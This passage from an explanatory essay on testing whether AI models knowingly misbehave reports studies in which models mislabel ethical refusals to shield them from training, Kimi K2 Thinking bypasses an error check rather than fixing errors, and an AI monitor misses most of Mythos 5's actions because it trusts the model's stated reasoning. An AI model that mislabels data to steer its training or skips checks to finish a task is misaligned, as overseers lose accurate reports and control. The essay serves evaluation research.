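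In the clearest experiment of this kind, Lynch and colleagues gave models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused, on ethical grounds, an operator's instruction, such as a request to help with mass surveillance. Each model had to label whether Sonnet had complied, and the correct label was always non-compliant. In one version of the prompt, transcripts labeled non-compliant would be used to train future models not to refuse in this way. In a reversed version, transcripts labeled compliant would be used as the bad examples.

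Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time in the first version and 3.3% in the reversed one. The transcripts and right answers were identical, so trouble understanding them can't explain the difference. Some models also identified the right label in their reasoning before giving the wrong one. When Lynch and colleagues let the models decline to answer, Opus 4.8 still mislabeled 16.7% of the transcripts in the first version.

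A prompt with no stated consequence gives a fairer estimate of the honest error rate than the 3.3% figure, because the reversed version gave the model a motive to choose the right label. Claude Mythos Preview was wrong 27.8% of the time with that neutral prompt and 85.6% when the right label would penalize refusals. Some of the baseline errors arose because models could treat an ethical refusal as compliance with some higher instruction. With a stricter definition of compliance, Mythos Preview's error rate in the first version fell to 6.7%, mostly because it declined to give a label.

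An incentive can also cause an honest mistake by drawing attention away from the danger. If the host stresses the budget, the assistant may spend its reasoning on prices and never get to the allergies. The evaluator could check for this with an equally demanding request that gives no reason to prefer satay, such as a strict limit on the number of pans. If the assistant then misses the allergy just as often, distraction is the more likely cause.

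*Model Incrimination*, a paper released in June 2026 under the title *Model Forensics*, used a similar approach to investigate shortcuts by Kimi K2 Thinking. The model had to add an automatic error check to a software library and then save its work, but the check blocked the save because the library already contained many errors. In 13% of runs, the model violated its instructions by bypassing the check instead of fixing the errors.

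The researchers predicted that a model avoiding effort would take the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. They also asked the model about the task as if someone else were doing it. The model never said that the errors should be left alone, so it probably hadn't misunderstood the instructions. They concluded that the model tended to avoid effort.

They then asked whether the model knew that the user would object to the shortcut. If it did, it might try to hide the shortcut, so they let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It was no more likely to choose a narrow review after taking the shortcut than after fixing the errors. They report no substantial evidence that the model knew it was acting against the user's wishes, but warn that this is only weak evidence that it didn't know. The model may have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice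 of review, or been willing to cut corners but not to cover them up.

An experiment can therefore establish a motive, as this one did, without showing that the model could tell what the user wanted. The knew-better test requires evidence of both.

Because nobody can check the true cause of a model's action, *Model Incrimination* relies on agreement between independent experiments. If the assistant wrote that the menu was safe and also said so when asked, both reports come from the same source and, like answers to repeated questions, may share an error. A change in the assistant's behavior when the price of satay changes would be better confirmation, because it doesn't depend on what the assistant says about itself.

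### Traces inside the network

Researchers can sometimes look for the inference in a model's internal activity. If they can read "peanut" from the network as the assistant chooses satay, the assistant has probably retrieved the bridge entity, but that is only part of the inference. Ruth's allergy and the peanuts in satay might both be readable without the assistant having connected them, just as DeepSeek V3 recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

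A trace of the conclusion itself would be better evidence. Anthropic looked for one in Mythos 5 with a tool that translates internal activity into sentences. Mythos 5's reasoning described the environment as simulated in 234 of its actions. In 44 of these, or 19%, the tool's output indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. Another tool found signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences describing the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

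These results suggest that the model may have had doubts it didn't write down, but Anthropic considers the results inconclusive on their own. The translation tool can produce false descriptions. It also described some of the model's answers as attempts to justify continuing, which may just be a fair summary of their text. Even an accurate reading would show only that the information was present, not that the model used it. To test whether the model used it, researchers could suppress the trace of danger while the assistant plans the menu. If the assistant had been avoiding satay because of the danger, it should then start serving it. If it had already been serving satay and continued to do so, that would suggest the trace had little influence on its choice.

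### The evaluator's own bias

Someone judging good evidence may still be too ready to say that the model knew. *The epistemic side-effect effect* (Beebe and Buckwalter, 2010) reported that people are more likely to say that someone knew about a side effect when it is bad than when it is good. The study used a story by the philosopher Joshua Knobe in which a company chairman starts a program to make money. The chairman has heard that the program will also harm the environment, or in the other version help it, but doesn't care.

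*Evaluative Effects on Knowledge Attributions* (2016), a review by Beebe, reports that several hundred undergraduates rated whether the chairman knew about the side effect, on a scale from −3 ("didn't know") to 3 ("knew"). The average was 2.25 when the program harmed the environment and 0.91 when it helped, although the chairman had the same information in both versions.

Later work suggests the effect is real. *Surprising connections between knowledge and action* (2012) reported further experiments in which concerns of this kind influenced whether people attributed knowledge. *Does reflection reduce the epistemic side‐effect effect* (2026) challenges the idea that people are simply making a mistake in the harmful case. Its three experiments used methods meant to reduce such mistakes, such as showing participants both versions together. If the effect isn't a careless error, telling evaluators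 to be careful may not remove it.

The participants were judging a person, so we don't know how strong the effect is when people judge language models. But an evaluator reviewing the satay menu knows that Ruth could have died, and that alone may make it seem more obvious that the assistant knew of the danger.

A judge can also be too lenient. Anthropic tested an AI monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript and found that it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it believed the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. It is therefore worth having one judge read only the actions and another read the model's explanation too.

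An evaluator can check for the bias that Beebe and Buckwalter found by giving a separate judge the same record with the harm removed. Suppose Ruth loves peanuts instead of being allergic to them, and the assistant serves her satay without mentioning the connection. If the judge wouldn't say that the assistant knew it was serving her something she loves, the original record doesn't show that it knew it was putting her in danger.
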